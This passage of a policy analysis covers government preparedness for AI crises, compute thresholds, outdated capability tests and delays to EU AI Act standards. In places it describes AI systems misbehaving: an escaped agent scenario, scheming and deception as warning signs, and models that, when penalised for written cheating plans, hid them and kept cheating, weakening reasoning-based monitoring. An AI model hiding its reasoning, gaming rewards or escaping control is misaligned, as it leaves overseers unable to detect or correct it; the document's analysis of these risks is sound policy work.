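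| Capability | Escaped AI agent | Attack on hospitals | Engineered virus | Election manipulation | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the responsible agencies together | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 1, *X* 1 | 3 |
| Cut off the servers running an AI system | *E* 3, *X* 2 | *E* 3, *X* 3 | – | *E* 1, *X* 2 | 1 |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | – | – | *E* 3, *X* 1 | – | 1 |

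Cutting off the servers stops the escaped agent without doing too much harm, so that scenario counts. It would also stop the attack on hospitals, but that scenario doesn't count because the hospitals run on the same servers and losing them would harm patients. The election scenario doesn't count either, because the false messages have already spread.

A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability is decisive (*E* = 3) and does no severe damage. Under this rule, coordinating the agencies falls from three scenarios to zero, while the other two capabilities still have one each. A government would start with coordination if it wanted to be a little better prepared for everything, but not if it wanted to be able to end particular crises.

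Counting the scenarios in which a capability helps doesn't show that it is "no-regret". Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but a capability that helped in 20 scenarios and did severe harm in five would still score 20. The score also leaves out the price of acquiring the capability. And because every scenario has the same weight, DNA screening's score would rise from one to two if the planners happened to think of a second virus.

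The team weighted the scenarios equally because estimating their likelihoods would bring back the forecasting problem the method is supposed to avoid. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of scenarios very important. All the scenarios in the library are also crises, so the count can't show whether a capability would be worth having if no crisis came.

### What the pilot found

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so its results are tentative. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would require one person to make 1,820 assessments. The team tried using language models as additional raters, which could make a full study practical, but researchers would first have to check the models' ratings against experts' ratings.

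Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other governments, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

The pilot is too small to establish the pattern, but if a larger study confirmed it, governments could begin with coordination before agreeing on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. Coordination may rank highly because the category is so broad. Almost any response goes better when agencies work together, so a rater can easily give it a 2.

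Still, the first steps the team suggests require few resources. A government would choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis, then check which working relationships it already has with AI developers, their customers and suppliers, and foreign regulators. Work by Chatham House, a London think tank, supports doing this early. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built many of these relationships during the emergency itself. During WannaCry, technical experts were useful partly because they could deal with each other outside ordinary diplomacy.

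The results for loss of control are less encouraging for a government that wants to start small. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were all indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". Even a complete set could be unreliable, because if each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

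The figure of 12 depends partly on how the team defined "necessary". A capability qualifies if the response would fail without it or without other measures that rely on it, so early steps such as detection tend to qualify. In a real emergency, officials might also find substitutes that the raters hadn't considered. But the general point is plausible, because an effective shutdown requires both detecting the problem and being able to carry out the order.

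Officials could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, where existing institutions can help, than in crises involving loss of control or concentration of power. The gap between the capabilities officials would need and those they could use without preparation was 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises, compared with 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power.

Preparing for the very worst outcomes might require only a few additional capabilities. Four containment capabilities, covering computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, appeared in scenarios that threatened human existence but not in those the team rated as global catastrophes. The team had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, so this list could change.

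The team also compared the scenarios in its library with five possible worlds that the UK's Government Office for Science had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but few fitted "Slow Burn", the one with the slowest AI progress. Someone who expects AI progress to stall could therefore accept all the ratings and still see little need to fund the capabilities.

### Plans for particular emergencies

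Wasil and colleagues started from three emergencies the US government could face: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each one, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed the ways officials could detect, prevent or respond to the threat, and looked for what was missing.

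In the first story, a company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Some employees think that the new model threatens national security and that their managers will let it do research on its own anyway. But they don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with laboratory staff, which would give these employees a chance to speak. A rating matrix might show that detection needs to improve, but it probably wouldn't show that employees who had already detected a danger had no one to report it to.

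RAND published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan in October 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a longer RAND report, also recommends prevention. It calls for governments to help protect model weights and training methods from theft, and for developers to build security into their systems from the start.

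The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, covers a wider range of AI security incidents. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises its September 2025 plan, which it modelled on the UK's approach to biological security. The plan has four aims:

- **Anticipation:** the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they know about.
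- **Preparation:** leading AI companies take part in regular tests of the national response.
- **Response:** the government has legal powers to direct companies during an acute incident.

CLTR had earlier called for a national system for reporting and investigating AI incidents and coordinating the response to major ones, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

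Mengesha and colleagues claim that RAND, Wasil's team and CLTR each examine only one kind of crisis in detail. That is unfair to Wasil's team, whose scenarios cover three of the four kinds. But one scenario per crisis is a narrow basis for planning. A government that prepared only for a foreign actor stealing a model might not be ready for an employee publishing it. A broad matrix and detailed scenarios complement each other fairly well, since planners could use the matrix to decide which capabilities to build and the scenarios to work out what each capability involves.

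### The Institute for Progress's low-regret measures

A low-regret measure is worth its cost even if the feared development never comes. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applied this idea to AI systems that automate AI research. It proposed that measures adopted now should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible
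- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse

The third criterion is closest to the usual meaning of "low-regret". Suppose, for example, that better security for hospital computers costs $100 million a year and prevents $80 million of ordinary cybercrime. If it would also avert $2 billion of damage in an AI-assisted attack, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1%. A measure that cost the same and averted the same attack damage, but had no everyday use, would need a chance above 5%. Officials still have to estimate how likely an attack is, but a much rougher estimate is enough.

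Many of the Institute's 23 recommendations meet this test easily. Stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease outbreaks would be useful even if AI did not advance. They could also make officials more willing to order drastic measures, such as a shutdown, because officials would know that hospitals and power companies could cope. Six recommendations concern technology for checking whether companies and countries keep their agreements. Another would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year.

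The Institute also wants that office to write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk and plans for moving researchers and computing power into safety work or commercial products if a company crossed one. The Institute thinks the main benefit would come from government and industry working through the problem together beforehand, and it isn't asking anyone to apply the guidelines now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that they aren't certain the benefits of deliberately pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, and their plan doesn't commit the government to doing it.

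The label is harder to defend for the seven recommendations that aim to extend the American lead over China. They include tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and more electricity and data centres for American developers. The Institute argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. But new data centres could also speed up the research it worries about.

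In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published by the research group AI Futures, Marsh is much less confident about such measures. A larger American lead might let US developers spend more on safety without falling behind, but it might also make the US government less interested in an agreement with China. Marsh says that opinions within AI Futures differ on whether export controls are good or bad. He is comfortable with only a few policies, mainly a congressional committee on advanced AI, a registry of AI chips, and a plan for refitting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Whether a measure is low-regret therefore depends on the planner's forecast of the race with China.

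### Capacity without duties

A government can build an excellent response team while developers keep taking the same risks. More AI experts in federal agencies would have made OpenAI's test environment more secure in July 2026 only if they could require changes or the company took their advice. CLTR called the UK's safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they rely heavily on voluntary commitments. Legislators might also fund a new office, tell voters they had dealt with AI safety, and never return to the harder question of what companies should have to do.

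Response capacity also does little about irreversible harm. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people will copy them within hours, and a response team can't retrieve the copies. Only a restriction that applies before publication can help.

Most advocates of building capacity also want companies to have some duties. The Institute for Progress asks Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protections and disclosures about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Its position on disclosure is close to that of Casper and colleagues, who want documentation rules now but would accept a delay for some limits on the technology itself. The Institute would also let the federal testing office place staff inside AI companies and pay for computing power for their safety teams. This funding could change some companies' behaviour without a mandate, though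 a company could refuse it.

The objection is therefore convincing against a policy of only building capacity, but much weaker against one that starts with both capacity and disclosure. Duties have a similar weakness when nobody can enforce them or act on the reports they produce.

Building capacity isn't completely neutral either. Marsh acknowledges that bringing more AI talent into the US government could make bad regulation more likely or help the executive branch take control of the industry. He considers these risks minor compared with the danger of officials not understanding what AI companies are doing. He also expects hiring to be difficult, because federal salaries are low for AI researchers and many of them are used to more independence than government jobs allow.

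### When to start building

Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method identifies "what to hold, not when to invest in contingent capability". They left timing out deliberately but call this "a real limit". A government can't build 65 capabilities at once, and the no-regret count doesn't show which can wait.

Planners could watch for warning signs and expand their preparations when these appear. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators for loss of control, including deception, manipulation of users or operators, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions. Such signs could justify spending on measures such as containment. But waiting for them works only for capabilities that a government can build in the time left after they appear.

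*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why that time may be short. AI might greatly speed up research, but public institutions would still have to follow their procedures. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced their COVID-19 vaccine trial results in 2020, almost a month passed before the US drug regulator's advisers held a key meeting. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments can change rules like this much more easily before an emergency than during one.

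A government should therefore consider lead times as well as scores when deciding which capabilities to build first. Suppose ministers need two months to agree on which agency would lead in a crisis, while training a team to shut down servers at several cloud companies takes two years. If they expect one year of warning, they have to start training the team now, even if coordination has the higher no-regret count. The pilot's ratings aren't enough to decide the order, because the "deployable" gate records only whether officials could improvise a capability in time, not how many months of preparation it would otherwise need.

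## How far future requirements can be foreseen

Each of the four positions depends on some foresight. Legislators who impose a duty now must choose its target, and those who wait must know what evidence would lead them to act. A trigger needs a test that will still work when a dangerous model arrives, and a government that builds capacity first must guess which capabilities it will need. Past planning suggests that people usually foresee the general danger better than the details a rule depends on, such as a threshold, a test or a method of protection.

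### The wrong pandemic

"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024). A health department briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic, then the top-ranked risk, at 3% a year because three pandemics had occurred in the 20th century, all of them influenza.

For each risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. They had only two for new human diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* gives the assumptions they made in 2019:

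| Scenario | People ill | Deaths | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 32.8 million | 820,000 | No allowance for measures to slow the spread |
| Other emerging disease | 2,000 | 200 | Basic contact tracing would control the outbreak |

COVID-19 fit neither scenario, because it spread on the scale of an influenza pandemic but was a coronavirus like SARS, which officials had used as the model for the smaller scenario. By January 2023 it had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, according to a speaker in the House of Lords (2023). Contact tracing, which can slow such a disease, appeared only in the scenario with 2,000 cases, so officials had not prepared to do it nationally.

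Several witnesses told the Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen this. The Inquiry disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could jump to humans and spread. The government's expert committee had said that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department still based its scenario on SARS alone, so its figure of 200 deaths left out the outbreaks that the committee could not estimate.

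The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and officials could not have planned for every possible disease. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it didn't have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. But one more scenario, for a widely spreading disease other than influenza, would have covered COVID-19. Officials correctly foresaw a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but they wrongly assumed they also knew how it would behave.

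### Short horizons and old scenarios

Officials can also miss a danger because they don't look far enough ahead. In 2021 the UK's risk assessment selected risks by their likelihood over the next two years, according to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Mengesha and colleagues add that it excluded anything with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* gives a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards, but still two years for malicious acts, because officials think those threats change faster.

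Looking two years ahead is not enough for a danger that takes longer to prepare for. If preparation takes thirty months, as in the earlier example, officials who first consider the danger when it is two years away are six months too late.

A short planning horizon also hides growing threats. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Martin Rees gave engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks as examples, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 0.3% over two years and 3.1% over five. Looking five years ahead instead of two raises the score from 2 to 3 on the government's five-point likelihood scale.

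Estimates of likelihood are less reliable over longer periods, and nobody has a credible one for AI over 20 years. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering therefore recommended that the government rely less on likelihood when setting priorities and focus more on impact and preparedness, and the Inquiry agreed.

The 2026 register now includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. Officials have stopped assuming that they know which disease will cause a pandemic, but they haven't greatly changed their view of how likely one is, since the old estimate of 3% a year works out at about 14% over five years. A similar entry for AI might describe the sudden failure of several essential services without specifying which model was responsible or why.

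After the attacks of September 2001, American planners wrote 15 national planning scenarios, mostly about terrorism. The scenarios stayed fixed while the threats changed and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, continued to influence the government's list of capabilities. Officials who write AI scenarios now could similarly give too much weight to agents that escape from tests, because that happened in July 2026.

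Adding more scenarios doesn't fully solve this. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, told the Lords committee that preparing too closely for a list of specific dangers can leave a country less able to handle others. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, wanted responses "that do not depend on having guessed what will happen", which is also the aim of capability-based planning. That approach suits emergency services better than legislation, because a law has to tell companies what to do.

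### AI forecasts checked against results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report.

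The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2024 that the problems in FrontierMath, a new test of advanced mathematics, would "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. That comparison was a little unfair to Tao, who had been commenting on the hardest problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI later released. Still, the prediction failed within two years. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on an even harder set of problems that Epoch had added in 2025.

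Other forecasts have predicted change too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Many countries still had a shortage of radiologists nearly a decade later.

The most worrying prospect for safety policy is that dangerous capabilities arrive early and safeguards arrive late. A small example comes from forecasts that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 of how well AI would do on several tests by mid-2022. Forecasters expected a top score of about 13% on competition mathematics, and the result was 50%. On a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading pictures, they expected about 70% and the result was 67%. One year and a handful of tests can't establish a pattern, but legislators should not assume that safeguards will improve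 as fast as capabilities.

Most of these forecasters were right about what AI would eventually do but wrong about when. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a capability, rather than on a particular date, avoids this mistake. But it works only if somebody can still measure the capability by then.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards that aged

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations and California's of 10²⁶ date from a period when developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. California's figure first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

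Developers have since made large gains in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to good answers. The other is letting the finished model use more computing power when it answers. The second change happened quickly. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and by June 2025 his expert group was already reporting a shift towards models that benefit from more time to process information, according to TIME.

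California's law has the same gap as the FRONTIER Act, because its threshold doesn't count the computing power used to answer questions. Suppose model A took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, while model B took 5 × 10²⁵ but can use a thousand times as much computing power on each answer. The law would cover only model A, even if model B were much better at finding security flaws.

Legislators can't easily fix this with a second threshold, because the computing power a model uses to answer a question depends on how much the customer spends, which might be a few pence or thousands of pounds. A regulator would have to choose a realistic budget and test what the model can do with it.

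A fixed threshold can also become too broad, so that a law meant for a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, developers would cross the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds in about a year and a half.

The EU partly allowed for both problems. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold is therefore a useful first filter, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

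Capability tests can also become outdated. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the test shows only that its limit is higher than the test can measure. If a law had required safeguards for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, nobody could have used this test to tell when the requirement took effect.

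METR could add longer tasks, but it would need people to complete them first. Having three people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, and the new test might be useful for only a year or two. A legislature that relies on a test therefore also has to pay to replace it.

Safeguards can become less effective even when developers know how to use them. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or another model can check it for signs of deception or sabotage. In September 2026 OpenAI said that this safeguard had become less dependable. Its researchers had found one cause in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave those plans out of its reasoning and often continued to cheat. If a law had required developers to use this check as their safeguard, they could have complied while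 the protection got worse.

### Three ways to word a duty

Legislators can require an outcome, a technique or a process. An outcome duty might require a developer to be able to stop its agents within ten minutes. A technique duty would require a specific method, such as installing a particular shutdown switch. A process duty would require the developer to assess the risk, write a plan, test it and report the results.

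Each would have fared differently in the cases above:

| Case | Outcome duty | Technique duty | Process duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | A duty to be able to slow any fast-spreading disease would have fitted | A duty to stockpile influenza drugs would have done little | Officials assessed the risk regularly and repeated the same mistake |
| Models use more computing power to answer | The duty still applies, if testers give the model a realistic budget | A limit on training misses the change | Developers report the change, if they must describe their methods |
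| Models outgrow a test | The duty remains, but nobody can check it | The required test becomes useless | Developers must look for a new test, but may choose an easy one |
| Written reasoning becomes less reliable | Developers must find another safeguard | Developers can comply with a weak safeguard | Developers must disclose the weakness |

An outcome duty stays relevant the longest, because the result the public wants changes more slowly than the methods for achieving it. But regulators need a test to enforce it. The duty's wording can also be too narrow, even when legislators are responding to a past event. For example, the American shutdown bill of July 2026 may not cover the breach that prompted it.

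Rules about specific techniques are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can check whether a technique is in use. They suit simple, stable methods such as tamper-proof logs. They can also preserve safeguards that developers would otherwise let weaken. For example, a model's written reasoning is a useful safeguard partly because of how developers train the model, so a rule against training methods that teach models to hide their reasoning might have kept it useful for longer. The rule could also have made models less capable or more expensive, and it would not have guaranteed that the reasoning was honest.

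Process duties require the least foresight, which is one reason to favour them when officials know little. Newsom's expert group recommended more transparency, including incident reporting, and left out the shutdown requirement that had helped make SB 1047 controversial. That was a reasonable choice in June 2025. But the group was also predicting that California could do without such a requirement for a while, and the breach of July 2026 made that prediction look doubtful.

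The UK's pandemic planning shows how a process can fail even when officials follow it. They revised the national risk assessment in 2014, 2016 and 2019, and kept the same two disease scenarios each time. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, complained repeatedly from 2013 that the assessment did too little to encourage prevention, but the government did not commission an outside review of it until 2021. A duty on AI developers to follow a process therefore needs outside reviewers, and somebody with the power to act when a company ignores them.

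It is probably best to put the outcome in the statute, use process duties to gather information, and leave most techniques to rules that officials can change.

### How to correct a rule, and what it costs

Kolt and colleagues compared four frameworks for governing AI and found that officials could revise all of them, but none specified what information should lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added a use of AI to its high-risk list. The researchers don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can write detailed rules for every possibility, and broad standards leave regulators room to respond to surprises.

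The disadvantage is a loss of legal certainty, the ability to know in advance what the law requires. If a law requires developers only to take "reasonable" precautions, they may not learn what that means until a court decides against them.

Legislators can be more precise if they put a threshold or list of accepted tests in an annex that an agency can change, much as the European Commission can already change the EU's computing threshold. But a developer might then start training a model under one rule and finish under another. A notice period reduces this problem but delays the correction. Legislators who delegate the detail also have to wait for another body to supply it, and the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI came late.

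Biden's executive order is an extreme example of a rule that was easy to change. He issued it without Congress in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies that had prepared to report to the government under the order no longer had to do so. The order's 10²⁶ threshold survived because state legislators had copied it.

Scheduled reviews give companies more certainty, because they know when a rule might change. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature has to adopt them. The interval between reviews matters because training computation would increase about 400-fold in four years if it continued to grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. However, more frequent reviews give companies more chances to lobby for weaker rules.

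A signpost is an observation that officials agree in advance will reopen a rule. Mengesha and colleagues recommend signposts for deciding when to revisit crisis scenarios, and an AI law could use them for its own details. For example, a regulator might have to act when:

- the best models complete 80% of the tasks in a required test
- a model below the computing threshold passes a test for a dangerous capability
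- outside researchers show that a required safeguard misses more than an agreed share of violations
- a serious incident occurs that no existing duty covers

The 80% rule would have prompted work on a new test before models reached the limit of the old one. A similar signpost for pandemics, such as a new coronavirus spreading between people in several countries, would have led planners to revisit the British scenarios when MERS spread in the 2010s. Companies can learn from signposts what would cause a change but not when it will come, and they may dispute whether the condition has been met. Signposts also cover only the developments somebody thought to list, so a law that uses them still needs scheduled reviews.

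Uncertainty about future requirements matters most when a company has to commit money long in advance, for example to a large training run. It matters much less for testing methods, which developers have to update anyway. Legislators could therefore guarantee several months' notice before changing which models a law covers, while letting the regulator replace an outdated test within weeks.

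## What happened when the EU set dates before the standards existed

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk AI. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply weren't ready, and legislators postponed the rules six days before they were due to take effect. This is the fullest test so far of setting an AI deadline before the technical work it depends on is done.

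The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group has sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants and some police work. The second affects the safety of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security.

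Most of these systems are much less capable than a frontier model, although companies may build them on top of one. The EU's experience is therefore better evidence about how long institutions take than about how hard it is to make frontier models safe.

### How a standard makes a rule checkable

EU law bans parts small enough to swallow or inhale in toys for children under three. Inspectors and manufacturers could disagree about what counts as small, so the European toy standard defines a test using a cylinder about the size of a small child's throat. A toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder.

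The AI Act is just as broad. It requires, for example, that the data used to train a hiring system be "sufficiently representative". A company needs to know which groups to compare, how large a difference is acceptable and how many records are enough. A standard can specify these, and companies and officials can then check a system against it.

A harmonised standard goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission requests it from CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, whose members are national standards organisations.
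2. A joint committee of experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and other organisations writes a draft.
3. The national organisations collect public comments, and the committee responds to them.
4. The national organisations vote on the final text.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, officials must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in some other way, but they must then show that they meet the requirements. Without a standard, makers of some biometric systems also can't assess their own products and must pay an outside body to do it. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, describes a similar problem with EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until standards arrived in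 2025.

### Forty-one months to the first standard

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and wanted them by April 2025. Starting early saved time, but the experts had to work from a law that negotiators were still changing.

The committee missed the April deadline, and the Commission revised its request that June. Sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, gives August 2025, which Euronews (2025) had already reported in April as the target. The committee's slides for national governments, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. The committee had finished nothing by August 2025.

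The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, about 38 months after the request. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The first standard therefore took about 41 months from the request to gain legal effect, whereas the Commission had allowed 23 months for the whole set. The others were still unfinished in late October.

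EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company assigns responsibility, controls changes to its systems and keeps documents. A company could have excellent procedures and still not know how accurate its hiring system has to be, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". The committee is still working on risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias.

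Unsurprisingly, quality management came first. Companies in other industries have used quality management standards since the 1980s, and an international standard for managing AI appeared in December 2023. A standard for bias or robustness needs agreed measurements, which are much harder to produce.

The committee gave governments three reasons for the delay. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Training and extra staff can help inexperienced drafters, but they can't quickly produce a measurement method that researchers haven't developed.

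Delays also happen when the technology is familiar. Smith points out that revising a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. The missed deadlines are therefore weak evidence that AI is impossible to standardise, and better evidence that 23 months was too short.

AI changed a great deal in those 41 months. When the Commission made its request, the leading model was GPT-4, which scored about three and a half minutes on METR's measure of task length. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 hours or more, over 250 times as long. These estimates are rough, and a tool for sorting job applications doesn't necessarily improve at the same rate. But the standards also have to cover new kinds of product. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they added a list of technologies for classifying the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and the list puts AI agents under "emerging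 AI technologies".

Quality management procedures should survive such changes better than robustness tests, because they don't depend much on how a model works.

### A readiness trigger or a fixed date

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act so that the high-risk rules would start only after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough help to comply. That help could be harmonised standards, the Commission's own technical specifications, or its guidelines.

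Companies would have six months after the confirmation to comply for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products, with a backstop date for each group. If *d* is the date of the confirmation, the starting dates would have been:

sensitive uses: the earlier of *d* + 6 months and 2 December 2027

regulated products: the earlier of *d* + 12 months and 2 August 2028

If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 January 2027, for example, the rules would have started on 1 July 2027 for sensitive uses and 1 January 2028 for products. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for sensitive uses.

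The EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council, dropped the trigger and turned the backstops into fixed dates. These were the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed. They are 16 months later than in the original law for sensitive uses and 12 months later for products.

Parliament adopted its position on the change on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed it on 8 July, according to the text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Parliament's research service states that the two bodies adopted the change on 29 May, which does not match the dates in the Official Journal.

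Negotiators had hoped for a deal in April, but a dispute over regulated products held it up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Careful companies therefore had to keep preparing for the August deadline without knowing whether it would hold. Companies that bet on a delay saved money, which may encourage others to do the same next time.

Fixed dates have two advantages over the trigger. Companies can plan for them, whereas the trigger might have given only six months' notice. Fixed dates also give companies a better reason to help finish the standards. Many of the experts on the committee work for companies that will have to comply. Slow drafting would have postponed those companies' duties under the trigger, at least until the backstop, but with a fixed date it leaves them facing the rules without a standard to follow.

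The trigger's advantage was that protection could have started earlier if work on the standards went well. It also gave the Commission considerable discretion, because the Commission could have counted its own guidelines as enough help. Only one standard was in place by October 2026, so an early start seems unlikely unless the Commission had relied on guidelines. So the choice between the trigger and fixed dates has probably made little difference to when the rules will start.

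The postponement can have effects long after it ends, because the rules generally don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they started, unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same version for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Companies update AI products often, so many older systems may come under the rules anyway, but the exception gives them a reason to avoid changes that would count as significant.

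### Who wanted the delay

Companies generally supported a delay but disagreed about its form. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that two telecommunications groups wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents small businesses, also wanted to tie the dates to the standards and official guidance, because its members needed both in order to comply. CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which legislators adopted.

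Consumer and civil society groups were more worried about losing protection. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and several other changes in the package. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions asked it to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act. Small businesses that answered the Commission's call for evidence mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

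The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Niestadt puts the maximum at €429.5 million a year. In Niestadt's breakdown, the new timetable would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. The largest saving, about €223 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI.

The missing standards were a real problem, but the package was also part of a wider campaign to reduce regulation and make European companies more competitive. For example, it also targeted the duty to train staff, which had nothing to do with the standards. The savings may be smaller than the Commission expected, because legislators kept a weaker version of that duty. Much of the saving from delaying the rules is also temporary, since companies will have to pay to comply once the rules start.

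The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This argument is unconvincing because the EU's own guidance calls for an assessment when the Commission has a choice between policy options, and here it had at least three: keep the original date and issue temporary guidance, use a trigger, or set later fixed dates. Legislators then chose a different option from the one the Commission proposed.

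Legislators postponed the rules without formally comparing the savings with the harm from leaving people unprotected for longer. Suppose that being wrongly rejected by a hiring or lending system costs a person €20,000 on average. About 10,000 additional wrongful rejections across the EU would cancel out even the highest estimate of the savings from the new timetable. The €20,000 is an invented figure, and nobody knows how many wrongful rejections the rules would prevent.

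### Marking AI-generated content

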